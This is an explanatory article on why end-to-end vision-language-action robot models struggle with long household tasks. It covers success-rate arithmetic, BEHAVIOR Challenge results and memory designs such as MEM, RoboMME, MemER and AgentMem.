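# Why end-to-end vision-language-action models struggle with long physical tasks, and whether separating planning from motor control helps

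## What is an end-to-end vision-language-action model, and what makes a task long?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and produces movements for a robot. In end-to-end control, one VLA receives the instruction for the whole task and produces movements until the task ends, with no separate planner to choose the steps. Robots controlled this way can fold a shirt or pick up a plate quite well, but they do much worse at cleaning a kitchen, which requires many such skills in sequence. A common response is a layered system, in which a slower model chooses each step and a faster one carries it out. Roboticists disagree about how much using two models helps.

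### From a vision-language model to a robot controller

Most VLAs are built from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The VLM has already learned many things a household robot needs to know from web data, such as what a plate looks like, what "the drying rack" refers to, and that milk goes in the fridge, but it hasn't learned how to close a gripper. Engineers add motor control through imitation learning. They collect demonstrations, typically recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control, and adjust the network's weights so that its predicted actions match the ones the person took. Training maximizes the average of log π(A | o, ℓ) over all the demonstrations, where π is the probability the model assigns to a short run of demonstrated actions A, given the observation o at that moment and the instruction ℓ.

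The model π0, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a good example. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) added 300 million new parameters for actions to PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters. They trained the model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, then on cleaner demonstrations of particular tasks, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest. They used both stages because good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them does not learn to recover from one. The larger, messier data contain recoveries, but the model also picks up sloppy habits from them. Learning to recover matters more as tasks get longer, since a robot that carries out many steps will eventually get one wrong.

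The VLM was built to produce text, so it needs a way to produce movement. The older method represents each movement as a series of discrete values, which the model outputs one at a time, as it would words. This makes training simple and fast, but producing movement this way is slow on a moving robot. The other method, which π0 uses, adds an action head, a smaller network that takes the VLM's internal features as input and generates a whole stretch of movement at once using a technique called flow matching.

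Flow matching trains the action head on mixtures of a demonstrated movement A and random noise ε, given by (1 − τ)ε + τA, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all demonstration). The action head learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time it starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps (ten in π0) in the direction it predicts. The method works even when demonstrators did the same thing in different ways. If half of them reached around a glass on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would knock the glass over, whereas flow matching can produce one route or the other.

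Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined the two answers in *π0.5*, the successor to π0. They first trained the model with actions as tokens, because that is quicker, and then added a flow-matching head for use on the robot.

### One control cycle

At the start of each cycle, π0 receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. It returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of 50 movement commands. On a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds to encode three images, 32 for the pass through the main network and 27 for the ten flow-matching steps, for a total of 73 milliseconds. Most of their robots accept 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. These robots carry out the first 25 commands, discard the rest and start the next cycle with new images. Their slower arms, which accept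 20 commands a second, carry out 16 commands before starting the next cycle.

Chunks are needed because one prediction takes 73 milliseconds, while a robot running at 50 commands a second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. Because each prediction covers many commands, the network can also be larger. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a VLA with 552 billion parameters whose main network runs once per chunk, while a small action head does the four flow-matching steps.

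However, the robot can't respond to new images within a chunk. If a plate slips just after a chunk begins, the model doesn't receive a new image until its next prediction, about half a second later. Black and colleagues tried averaging overlapping chunks to smooth the transitions between them, but this made performance worse. The more recent π0.7 computes its next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the last one. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the chunks would still fit together.

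At two cycles a second, a fifteen-minute job takes about 1,800 of them. In many VLAs nothing passes from one cycle to the next. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, list π0, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 among the leading models that act on the current observation alone. Such a policy has the form

π(a | o, ℓ)

where a is the action chunk, o the current observation and ℓ the instruction. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, treat this as a special case of a more general policy π(a | h, ℓ), in which h is the full history of what the robot has observed and done.

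Under the shorter formula, two moments with the same images and joint angles get the same distribution of actions, whatever happened beforehand. The only record of the robot's earlier work is the state of the room. That is often enough, since an empty counter and a full rack are fairly clear evidence that someone has put the dishes away.

π0.5 complicates the picture a little. Before each chunk it has a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", which the same network has produced, so it is not end-to-end control in the strictest sense. But it chooses those words from the current observation too.

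### Where the models stand in late 2026

RT-2, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, popularized the term "vision-language-action model" and output its actions as tokens. π0, introduced in October 2024, used flow matching to generate chunks of actions, which made fast, dexterous tasks such as folding laundry practical.

Several makers have since released newer models. Physical Intelligence published π0.7, with about 5 billion parameters, in April 2026 and opened its latest models to outside developers in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* pairs a VLA with a separate reasoning model that makes the plans. NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 on November 9, 2026 (Docca, *Practice Makes Precise*, 2026). GR00T 2 predicts future camera images together with the actions, so it is not quite a VLA in the usual sense. Its makers call it a world action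 model. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) explains that this design lets it learn from ordinary video of people at work, about 403,000 hours of it. The same article notes that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra can now control robots directly.

Some models now use memory. π0.7 takes up to six past frames from each camera, one second apart, so the formula π(a | o, ℓ) no longer describes it. But in the conference talk *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) said that most robot policies have no memory and gave π0.5 and GR00T as examples.

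*GR00T N1* (2025) calls its design "dual-system", with the VLM as System 2 and the action head as System 1. Both are parts of one model, and the VLM passes its internal features to the action head, so GR00T N1 counts here as a single VLA. Other papers use the same terms for a planner that hands subtasks to a separate motor policy.

### What makes a task long

Papers use "long-horizon" fairly loosely, often for any task that takes minutes, but duration is a poor way to define it. The hardest tasks in the π0 paper, including laundry folding, took between 5 and 20 minutes. But folding a pile of laundry repeats the same routine, and the robot can nearly always tell from the table whether it should flatten a crumpled shirt or fold a flat one next. Torne and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that earlier robots had already worked for long stretches. They say a task calls for memory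 when its subtasks come in a flexible order and the cameras often cannot show its state.

A long-horizon task is more usefully defined by how its steps depend on each other than by how long it takes. It requires many subtasks, each of which starts from whatever state the earlier ones left behind, and the right next step may depend on something that happened several steps ago. Such tasks usually last minutes as a result.

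The number of subtasks in a task depends on how finely a paper divides it, so counts from different papers may not be comparable. The language labels for π0 cover about two seconds of movement each, so clearing twelve objects from a table takes around 30 instructions. Torne and colleagues use much larger units, and their kitchen-cleaning task, which can take up to fifteen minutes, averages 8 subtasks.

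A simplified version of that kitchen task will be the example from here on. A robot has to clear a kitchen counter that holds a bag of rice, a can of soup and a dirty plate. It must open the cupboard, put the rice in, put the soup in and close the door; then it must pick up the plate, wash the front, wash the back and stand it in the drying rack. That makes eight subtasks, and their order is only partly fixed. The plate could come first, but the cupboard door must be open before the rice goes in and should stay open until the soup is in. The robot can easily lose track of what it has done, because a plate lying in the sink shows only one face and the cupboard may be out of view once the robot has turned to the sink.

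A robot can fail at such a task in four main ways. It may forget what it has done, and wash the front of the plate, turn it over, then turn it back and wash the front again. It may choose a wrong step, such as closing the cupboard while the soup is still on the counter. It may omit a step, such as closing the cupboard door after putting everything away. Or it may stall, and keep holding the plate under the tap even though it can do everything that remains. These failures can overlap, since a robot may leave the door open because it has no record of opening it, and a video does not always show which one occurred.

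### Two ways of keeping score

Researchers grade these runs by success rate, the share of runs in which the robot completed the entire task, and by progress score, which gives partial credit. For π0, Black and colleagues wrote a rubric for each task. Clearing a table earned one point per correctly sorted object, and laundry folding earned up to four points per garment, for taking it out of the bin, flattening it, folding it and stacking it. For π0.5, a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

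Suppose a robot does everything in the counter task except close the cupboard, in all ten runs. With one point per subtask, its progress score is 87.5% and its success rate is zero. Suppose another robot completes the task in five runs and freezes at the start of the other five. It gets 50% on both measures. The first robot ranks higher on progress and the second on success rate, and both rankings are valid. Which robot a household would want depends on which step was missed, and a rubric that gives every step equal points doesn't account for that. An open cupboard is a nuisance, but putting a plate in the rack with one side unwashed defeats the purpose of the task.

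The progress score is useful on hard tasks, where every system may have a success rate near zero and success rates alone would leave nothing to compare. But it can also make a robot look more capable than it is. A reader who sees "80%" may picture a robot that finishes four jobs in five, when it may finish none. Some papers mix the two measures. Ai and colleagues report success rates for some of π0.7's tasks and progress for others, and the published results for GR00T 2 also include both. More human video reportedly raised GR00T 2's progress score on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%, and its reported success rate on 50 tasks new to the robot was 40% without any demonstrations. The 40% should not be compared directly with the two progress scores.

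Both measures are also based on few runs, because each run needs a real robot and a person to reset the kitchen. The Physical Intelligence papers typically use ten runs per task and model. If a robot succeeds in seven of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 35% to 93%. For the same average, progress scores usually vary less from run to run than success-or-failure results, and never more, but a ten-point gap between two systems on a single task is still weak evidence that one is better.

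## How much does performance fall as tasks get longer?

VLAs now score around 95% on some benchmarks of short tasks. On the 100 simulated household chores of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which take people about six minutes each, the winning system completed 48% of its runs. Some of that gap arises because the success rates of individual steps multiply over a longer task. Much of the rest comes from harder tasks and from what a robot does after its first mistake.

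### Multiplying the odds

If a robot must get all n steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, it completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time, and at 95% per step, it completes a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. The kitchen counter task has eight subtasks, so a robot with a 90% success rate on each would complete it about 43% of the time. To complete it in nine runs out of ten, the robot would need a success rate of nearly 99% per subtask.

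Progress scores fall more slowly than success rates as tasks get longer. If a robot has probability p of completing each of n steps and stops at its first mistake, its expected progress is (p + p² + … + pⁿ)/n, because it earns credit for a step only if it has completed all the earlier ones. For ten steps at 90% each, expected progress is 59%, compared with a success rate of 35%. If mistakes don't block later steps, expected progress stays at 90% however long the task is.

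The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard, which they rarely are. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and a tenth succeeds 30% of the time, the average is 92%. Putting that average into the formula gives 44%, but the true figure is 27%, because the task can't succeed more often than its hardest step. The formula can also underestimate success, because failures tend to cluster in particular runs. If every step succeeds in half of the kitchens and each step succeeds 80% of the time in the other half, the average is 90%. The formula then predicts that the robot will complete 35% of ten-step tasks, but it completes 55%.

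### After the first mistake

In the formula, each step either succeeds or ends the run, but a real step can also make the next one easier or harder. A robot may put a bag of rice in the cupboard but leave it leaning against the door frame, so the door won't close. Some mistakes also matter much more than others, since a robot can pick up a dropped can but can't do much about a broken plate.

Policies that learn by imitation are also prone to compounding error. A small deviation gives the policy camera images that differ a little from those in its demonstrations. This makes its next prediction slightly worse, which takes it further from the demonstrations, and the cycle repeats.

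A simple calculation shows why this gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance on each control cycle of a slip that takes it outside its training data. Over the 1,800 cycles of a fifteen-minute job, a policy that recovers at once spends an average of 0.18 cycles outside that data. A policy that never recovers spends about 150, because it stays outside for the rest of the job after its first slip. Doubling the length of the job doubles the first figure but nearly quadruples the second.

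*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry to the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, which was trained on demonstrations that lacked recoveries from mistakes. When the people recording the demonstrations failed at a step, they went back to the start of that step and tried again, so the recordings contain almost no mistakes. The trained policy would sometimes miss an object, close its gripper on empty air and get stuck, because the data had almost no examples of a robot reopening its gripper. The team added a hand-written rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it never closes in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common.

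Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics found similar evidence with a real robot. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), they had it make pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes, and measured how often it recovered after failing at either of two steps that involve handling the filter. When the same policy simply tried again, it succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With a small added network that takes recent history into account, it succeeded in 94 and 82. A retry therefore can't be assumed to have the same chance of success as the first attempt, because the policy starts from a state that its own failure produced and may not have learned what to do differently.

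### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

Much of the public evidence on long tasks comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), a competition that began with 50 household tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a radio, putting away Halloween decorations and cooking hot dogs. A robot with two arms and a mobile base has to move between rooms as well as handle objects. The organizers supplied 200 demonstrations of each task, 10,000 in all. The demonstrations average 6.6 minutes, and those for the longest tasks average 14. In 2025 the robot was allowed twice the average human time for each task. Object positions change from run to run, but the tasks are the same as in the demonstrations, so a policy doesn't need to follow new instructions.

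The organizers rank teams by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions, such as the plate being in the rack, that hold at the end of a run. If a goal allows alternatives, the score uses the one that best matches the final state, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). This progress score counts only results, so in the counter task a robot would earn nothing for opening the cupboard unless it then put something in.

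Q-scores can be far higher than success rates. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runner-up in 2026 averaged a Q-score of 0.71 on sorting vegetables but completed the task in only 1 of 30 runs.

The top three in each year scored as follows on hidden test instances, which the teams could not practice on:

| Year | Team | Q-score | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
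| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Comet (NVIDIA) | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2025 | SimpleAI Robot | 0.159 | 10.8% |
| 2026 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |

In 2025, the winner completed 62 of 500 runs and the runner-up 57, while ten of the 18 teams completed fewer than 2% of their runs. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Openpi Comet* that the runner-up completed 22 of the 50 tasks at least once.

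### How the 2025 winner worked, and why it failed

The Robot Learning Collective, a small independent team, started from π0.5. Because the 50 tasks were fixed, they replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each task. They trained one model on all 50 tasks for 15 days on eight high-end GPUs, then trained it further on separate groups of tasks. The final entry switched between four versions of the model depending on the task.

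Larchenko and colleagues' main change for long tasks was stage tracking. A robot's camera images are nearly the same when it has just picked up a radio as when it is about to put it back, so a policy without memory can't choose the right action. The team divided each demonstration into 5 to 15 stages of equal duration and trained the model to predict the current stage from the images and the task. The system keeps the last three predictions, moving forward a stage if two of them match the next stage and back a stage if all three match the previous one. The model receives the current stage as an extra input. The team calls this "System 2", but it is a small addition to a single network, with no separate planner.

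It's unclear how much stage tracking helped, because the team had little money for controlled comparisons. In the closest test, a year later, He and colleagues gave their own system either predicted stages or stages based on elapsed time. Over 100 tasks, it completed 26.9% of runs with predicted stages and 25.2% with time-based ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But elapsed time already indicates roughly how far along a policy should be, so the benefit over having no stages at all may be larger.

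Larchenko and colleagues labeled the failures on 15 of the tasks by cause. The labels are subjective, but about a third of the failures came from clumsiness in picking things up or letting them go. The next most common cause was doing things in the wrong order, which included stopping too early. The third was confusion, where the robot behaved strangely, probably because it had reached a state unlike anything in its training data.

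The team concluded that duration was not a fundamental obstacle. Longer tasks have more steps, so completing all of them is harder, but the robot could still complete many. The tasks it never completed usually had either one step that needed great precision, which human operators often failed too, or a sequence slightly beyond what the model could follow. This fits the arithmetic for steps of unequal difficulty better than a steady decline with length.

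### What changed in 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) kept the original 50 tasks and added 50 new ones, with 20,000 demonstrations in all. The time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. The organizers allowed only one run per test instance to prevent teams from picking their luckiest runs.

The winning success rate rose from 12.4% in 2025 to 48.2% in 2026. The new tasks don't account for this gain, because the 2026 runner-up completed 38.1% of its runs on the original 50 tasks, using the public test instances. The 2025 winner had completed 11.2% on those tasks, with more time. If every task had ten equally hard steps, the winning rates would correspond to roughly 81% and 93% success per step.

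The North Star won in 2026, and a Huawei team of the same name finished fourth in 2025 with a Q-score of 0.120. The leaderboard lists the winning method as hierarchical (layered) with recursive self-improvement (the system helps to improve itself). It is hard to tell from this result how much the layers contributed, because the teams also used different models, data and amounts of computing power.

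The second-place team, He and colleagues, used Cosmos 3, a world action model from NVIDIA with 16 billion parameters. They added a separate network to estimate progress, along with small sets of extra weights for skills such as opening and placing, and for 17 groups of tasks. They put tasks that start in the same room of the same house into different groups, because those tasks look alike at first but require different actions. They also calculated that the system would complete 79.5% of test instances if they could pick the best result for each one from all their past evaluations. Picking the best of many attempts inflates the score of any system that sometimes gets lucky, but the result still suggests that the robot can do most of these tasks, though not consistently.

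The 2025 winners returned with a single model for all 100 tasks and finished ninth. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Q-score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. The team trained this model for longer because they thought the first was undertrained, but they also fixed bugs and changed how tasks were divided into stages. The old stages were equal slices of time, and only about half of the frames in a typical stage belonged to its most common step. The new stages follow the actual steps of the task.

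On ten tasks that the team reviewed in both years, full success rose from 20% to 36%. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes (an episode with two causes counts half toward each). Failures from clumsiness rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2. The team thinks this is because more runs now reach the difficult grasps. If that is right, fixing one kind of failure in a long task will often raise the count of another, so failure counts alone are a poor guide to which skills have improved.

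The new model could also fail badly when the scene changed. Its Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to zero. In seven of the ten runs, the tray of bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimeters lower than in any of the demonstrations. The other three runs also scored zero, so the lower shelf probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

Even on the same task, results depend heavily on the system. In tests for *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 completed the trash-collecting task in 1 of 20 runs after training on the challenge's data, while the system built by He and colleagues completed it in all 30 runs. A low score from one VLA therefore doesn't establish the limit for tasks of that length.

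### What short benchmarks hide

Researchers have used "long-horizon" for much shorter tasks than these. CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, gives a robot up to five instructions in a row, and LIBERO, another such benchmark, calls one of its task sets LIBERO-Long. *RoboCerebra* (Han, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with demonstrations about six times as long as those in existing long-horizon datasets. The table compares typical lengths. A control step is one command to the robot.

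| Benchmark | Parts of a task | Control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier multi-step benchmarks, such as CALVIN and LIBERO-Long | Typically 2 to 5 subtasks | Typically under 500 |
| RoboCerebra | 9.1 subtasks on average | 2,972 on average |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025 | Typically 5 to 10 different skills, some repeated | About 11,900 on average |

The BEHAVIOR average for 2026 is about 10,550 control steps. Step counts are only roughly comparable because simulators accept different numbers of commands per second. The scores aren't directly comparable either, because Han and colleagues use "success rate" to mean the share of required changes that the robot makes to the objects, which is a measure of progress.

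A robot that scores well on short tasks can still fail often on long ones. Suppose a robot completes 95% of its runs on two-step tasks, or about 97.5% per step. At that rate, it would complete 60% of twenty-step tasks. A robot that scores 98% on the same two-step tasks would complete 82% of the twenty-step ones. With only a few dozen two-step runs each, it would be hard to tell the two robots apart.

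Short benchmarks also reset the scene after every task, so a robot never has to deal with the mess it left from an earlier task and has little chance to lose track of what it has done. Adding more short tasks wouldn't reveal these problems.

The coffee-making researchers tested one action model design on both short and long tasks. It averaged 94% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of short two-armed tasks. In their own tests on the public instances of the 2026 BEHAVIOR tasks, it completed 40.6% of runs. Their entry under that method's name officially scored 30.9% on the hidden instances. The two benchmarks differ in more than length, since the BEHAVIOR robot also has to find its way around a house.

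Real robots may be less reliable to start with. On 12 real tabletop tasks, with 20 trials each, the same design succeeded 58% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 27%. At 58% per task, a robot would complete five such tasks in a row about one time in fifteen, assuming the results were independent.

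## What goes wrong when a robot has no memory?

Suppose the robot in the counter task is holding a plate under the tap, with the clean front facing the camera. It should turn the plate over if it has washed only the front, but put it in the rack if it has already washed the back and turned the plate again. The images and joint angles can be the same in both cases, so a policy that receives nothing else can't reliably choose the right action.

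### Guessing from the present

Training makes the guess fairly predictable. A memoryless policy matches its demonstrations best when

π(a | o, ℓ) = Σₕ P(h | o, ℓ) p(a | h, ℓ)

Here P(h | o, ℓ) is how often history h preceded observation o in the demonstrations, and p(a | h, ℓ) is the chance that a demonstrator with that history took action a. The policy reproduces the mix of actions demonstrators took when the scene looked like this. If half of them turned the plate and half put it in the rack, the ideal memoryless policy does each with probability one half. A larger network or more demonstrations would only bring a trained policy closer to that mix.

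Torne and colleagues tested π0.6, the Physical Intelligence model between π0.5 and π0.7, without memory. In one test, a person put an object in one of four drawers while the robot watched, and the robot then had to fetch it without opening a wrong drawer. It succeeded 25% of the time, the rate expected from chance. In another, the robot had to put two scoops of coffee beans in a grinder and replace the lid. It succeeded 50% of the time, which the team also attributes to chance. But a robot that decided whether to stop by tossing a fair coin after each scoop would stop at exactly two only 25% of the time, so the images may have helped a little, perhaps by showing the level of the beans.

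A robot with no memory may guess in a consistent way and sometimes be right, so a single successful run doesn't show that it remembered anything. In *AgentMem* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to cover three blocks with cups and then lift the cup hiding the green one. π0.5 tended to lift the rightmost cup, regardless of which block was under it. The green block was under that cup in a third of the trials, and π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 15.

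A lack of memory also makes it harder to recover from mistakes, since a robot that misses an object and returns to where it started is likely to miss the same way again. Torne and colleagues tested this with chopsticks on a table lower than any in the training data, and with a fridge whose door could open from either side, with no visible sign of which. They fine-tuned π0.6 with and without memory on the same human corrections. The version with memory was much better at changing its grasp height or trying the other side of the door. These tasks need far less than a minute of memory, so the problem isn't limited to long chores.

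### Why not give the robot its whole history?

Feeding all the past images into the policy would give the robot a memory, but the amount of data grows quickly. At one frame per second from each of four cameras, a fifteen-minute job produces 3,600 images. π0.5 turns each image into 256 tokens, the units the network processes, so the full history would come to about 920,000 tokens. The robot would have to wait for the network to process them before it could move.

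A second difficulty is causal confusion, in which a policy learns to copy its past actions instead of responding to the scene. An arm that is moving left in a demonstration is nearly always still moving left a moment later. A model that receives the arm's recent movements can therefore predict the next one quite well without using the position of the cup the arm is reaching for. Its training error is low, but on a real robot it may continue a movement that was wrong from the start. Torne and colleagues note that adding memory made policies worse in several earlier projects, partly for this reason.

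The histories also differ between training and use. Demonstrators usually pick up a bowl on the first try, so the record of a demonstration is "pick up bowl, place bowl in cabinet". A robot may need three attempts, which gives it a record unlike any in the training data. A memoryless policy has an advantage here because it sees only the current scene, which looks the same once the bowl is in the gripper, however many attempts that took. In *MemER*, Sridhar, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out that the mismatch gets worse as the history gets longer.

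The delay from processing past video has become less of an obstacle, at least for short histories. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA up to a minute of video, about 5,600 tokens, and processes most of it while the robot is still carrying out its previous action chunk. This cuts the wait for a decision from 1.02 seconds to 0.68, close to the 0.65 seconds the same model needs for a single frame. With an artificial 45-minute history, the wait falls from 32.1 seconds to 1.18, but this doesn't show that a robot could make good use of that much video.

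### How MEM divides up the past

MEM, which Physical Intelligence published in March 2026, stores recent events as video and older ones as text. The robot may need to see exactly how its last grasp failed, but for something it did ten minutes ago, a phrase such as "the soup is in the cupboard" is usually enough. Torne and colleagues split the policy into two parts:

- The high-level policy π_HL(l′, m′ | o, m, g) takes the current observation o, the summary so far m and the overall goal g. It produces the next subtask instruction l′ and an updated summary m′.
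- The low-level policy π_LL(a | recent o, l′, g) takes a short run of recent observations, the subtask instruction and the goal. It produces the action chunk a.

The summary is ordinary text that the model rewrites as it goes. In the counter task it might read, "I put the rice and soup in the cupboard, closed the door and washed the front of the plate." That is enough for the robot to decide what to do with the plate. To create training examples, the team gave a language model the list of subtasks from each recorded run, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to keep only what still mattered. The language model shortens three bowls of different colors to "three bowls" and can leave out failed attempts. A robot that needs three tries to pick up a bowl then has much the same summary as one that needs a single try.

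The low-level policy uses a video encoder to process recent frames efficiently. An ordinary image encoder divides a picture into patches and compares every patch with every other. With n patches per image and K frames, comparing all the patches across all the frames takes on the order of n²K² operations. MEM's encoder compares patches within each frame and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch in earlier frames. This takes on the order of Kn² + nK² operations. With 1,000 patches and 18 frames, the number falls from 324 million to about 18 million. The encoder then passes on only the current frame's features, which include information from the earlier frames, so the rest of the network has no more to process than it would with a single frame.

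The team trained the model on six frames at one-second intervals and later extended this to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds, so information about anything older has to be in the text.

MEM was tested on tasks that take up to fifteen minutes. In one, the robot had to fetch the ingredients and cookware for a recipe from around an unfamiliar kitchen, then close the drawers and doors. In another, it cleaned a kitchen and had to remember whether it had put soap on the dishes and washed both sides. It also made a grilled cheese sandwich, which required cooking each side for 30 seconds to three minutes. On the recipe and cleaning tasks, MEM did far better than π0.6 without memory, based on ten runs per policy for each task or recipe.

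Removing the video memory meant the robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate or wiping a surface and carry on indefinitely. Removing the text summary made it lose its place in the recipe and leave doors open. A plain list of all the earlier subtask instructions worked much worse than the summary, because the list filled up with repeated attempts that rarely appear in demonstrations.

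Simpler forms of memory helped with some tasks but not others. A record of the robot's own joint positions helped it count scoops, because the arm does the scooping, but did not help it remember which drawer a person had used. Averaging all past images into a single token lost too much detail for tasks such as tracking several coffee mugs.

On tasks that don't need memory, such as folding shirts and building boxes, MEM performed about as well as π0.6, so causal confusion doesn't seem to have hurt its performance. The team credits MEM's varied training data, which is plausible. A version that got the video encoder only in the final stage of training was noticeably worse at using memory, but the team didn't test the effect of variety separately.

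MEM is partly layered, since one part chooses subtasks and another carries them out, so its success isn't evidence for end-to-end control. It is also weak evidence for layering, because the comparisons that removed the video or the summary kept the division between the two parts and therefore measured only the value of memory.

### Fourteen kinds of memory on one model

The MEM tests used Physical Intelligence's own tasks and robots, so the results are hard to compare with anyone else's. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared benchmark of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that a robot can't solve reliably from the current images alone. Four involve counting, four tracking hidden objects, four identifying an object from an earlier event and four imitating a demonstrated movement. The tasks average 481 control steps, so they test memory more than the ability to complete long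 tasks.

The team added 14 kinds of memory to π0.5 and trained them all on the same 1,600 demonstrations. They fall into three groups:

- Text memory (two variants). A separate VLM chooses the next subgoal from the current image and a list of its own earlier subgoals, and π0.5 carries it out. One variant uses words alone, and the other adds the image coordinates of the target.
- Visual memory (six variants). The policy receives a selection of features from past images, either from evenly spaced frames or from the patches that changed most.
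- Recurrent memory (six variants). The policy keeps a fixed-size internal state and updates it with each new frame, without storing the frames themselves.

The way memory is connected to a policy can matter as much as what the memory contains. The team tried three ways of connecting visual and recurrent memory. The best let the memory adjust the internal signals of the action head, which left the original VLM largely undisturbed. With evenly spaced frames, this method scored 44.5%, compared with 30.7% when the team fed in the same features alongside the current images.

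| What chooses or informs the actions | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 without memory | 17.9% |
| π0.5 with a record of its past actions | 19.7% |
| Best recurrent memory | 22.4% |
| Trained planner, subgoals with coordinates | 32.7% |
| Best visual memory inside the policy | 44.5% |
| Perfect subgoals, words only | 49.6% |
| Perfect subgoals with coordinates | 84.1% |
| People choosing the steps, with flawless execution | 90.5% |

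The perfect subgoals came from the simulator, which tracks where everything is and when a step is complete. The people watched video of each task and picked the next step from a list, and a program then carried it out without error. Their 90.5% therefore measures human memory and judgment, not how well a person would steer the arm.

The separate planner did worse in these results than memory inside the policy, but most of its failures came from the subgoals it chose, not from splitting the work. The same policy scored 32.7% with the trained planner and 84.1% with perfect subgoals. When the task was to swing a cube back and forth a set number of times, success rose from 7.3% with the trained planner to 100% with perfect subgoals. Better planning would do little for inserting a peg, where even perfect subgoals gave only 15.6%.

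The planner also received only the current image, a list of the instructions it had already given, and any video shown at the start of the task. Dai and colleagues turned off π0.5's own ability to choose subtasks, so the benchmark doesn't compare a separate planner with one built into the policy. The 84.1% result depends on a source of perfect information that no real robot has. It shows that π0.5 can do most of these tasks when given exact instructions, but not that a planner can produce those instructions.

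The best kind of memory depended on the task. Visual memory scored 66.7% at retracing a route around some sticks, compared with 6.0% for the planner's subgoals with coordinates, probably because a path is hard to put into words. The planner was better at remembering which container hid a cube, scoring 88.7% against 32.7%. Across four counting tasks, the best visual memory averaged more than 65% and the best trained planner 44.6%. Dai and colleagues conclude that text memory excels at counting, but this is true of only two of the four tasks.

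In real-robot tests with ten trials on each of four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 40 trials without memory, 25 with visual memory and 19 with planner subgoals. Either kind of memory was clearly better than none. The difference between 25 and 19 could easily be chance, and the two methods compared very differently from task to task. Planner subgoals did better at putting a set number of fruits in a container (9 of 10 trials, against 6 for visual memory) but worse at copying a drawn pattern (2 of 10, against 8).

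### What a planner needs to remember

MemER gives the planner pictures as well as words. The planner is a VLM that Sridhar and colleagues trained to look at recent frames, choose the next subtask and nominate any frames worth keeping. A simple program groups nominations that are close together in time and keeps the middle one from each group. If the planner nominates frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, and the program groups those no more than five frames apart, it keeps frames 3 and 10. The planner sees up to eight of these keyframes at each decision, about once a second. The motor policy, a version of π0.5, receives only the current images and the subtask.

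In one test of MemER, objects were spread over three bins and the robot had to find them one after another. A robot that had already looked in a bin could go straight back to it for the next object. MemER needed only 50 demonstrations per task, plus 10 to 15 corrections, because its vision-language model could already interpret video.

Dai and colleagues found that MemER scored 42.4% on RoboMME, almost as high as the best visual memory, but used nearly five times as much computation as π0.5 alone. The benchmark *RoboMemArena* (2026) reports a similar advantage over having no memory on five real-robot tasks, where π0.5 averaged 20% and MemER averaged 40%. The benchmark's own system, PrediMem, averaged 52%.

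A planner that remembers the right object still has to tell the motor policy which one it is. This is harder than it sounds. If a robot must "pick up the container that hides the green cube", and all the containers look alike, the instruction leaves the motor policy with the same memory problem as before. Hu and colleagues built a system, AgentMem, whose planner keeps keyframes, its earlier subgoals and short written facts, and can also point to a target in the current image. They compared four versions on six tasks, with 900 trials each:

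| | Words only | Words and pointing |
|---|---|---|
| No memory beyond recent frames | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Full memory | 22.9% | 67.0% |

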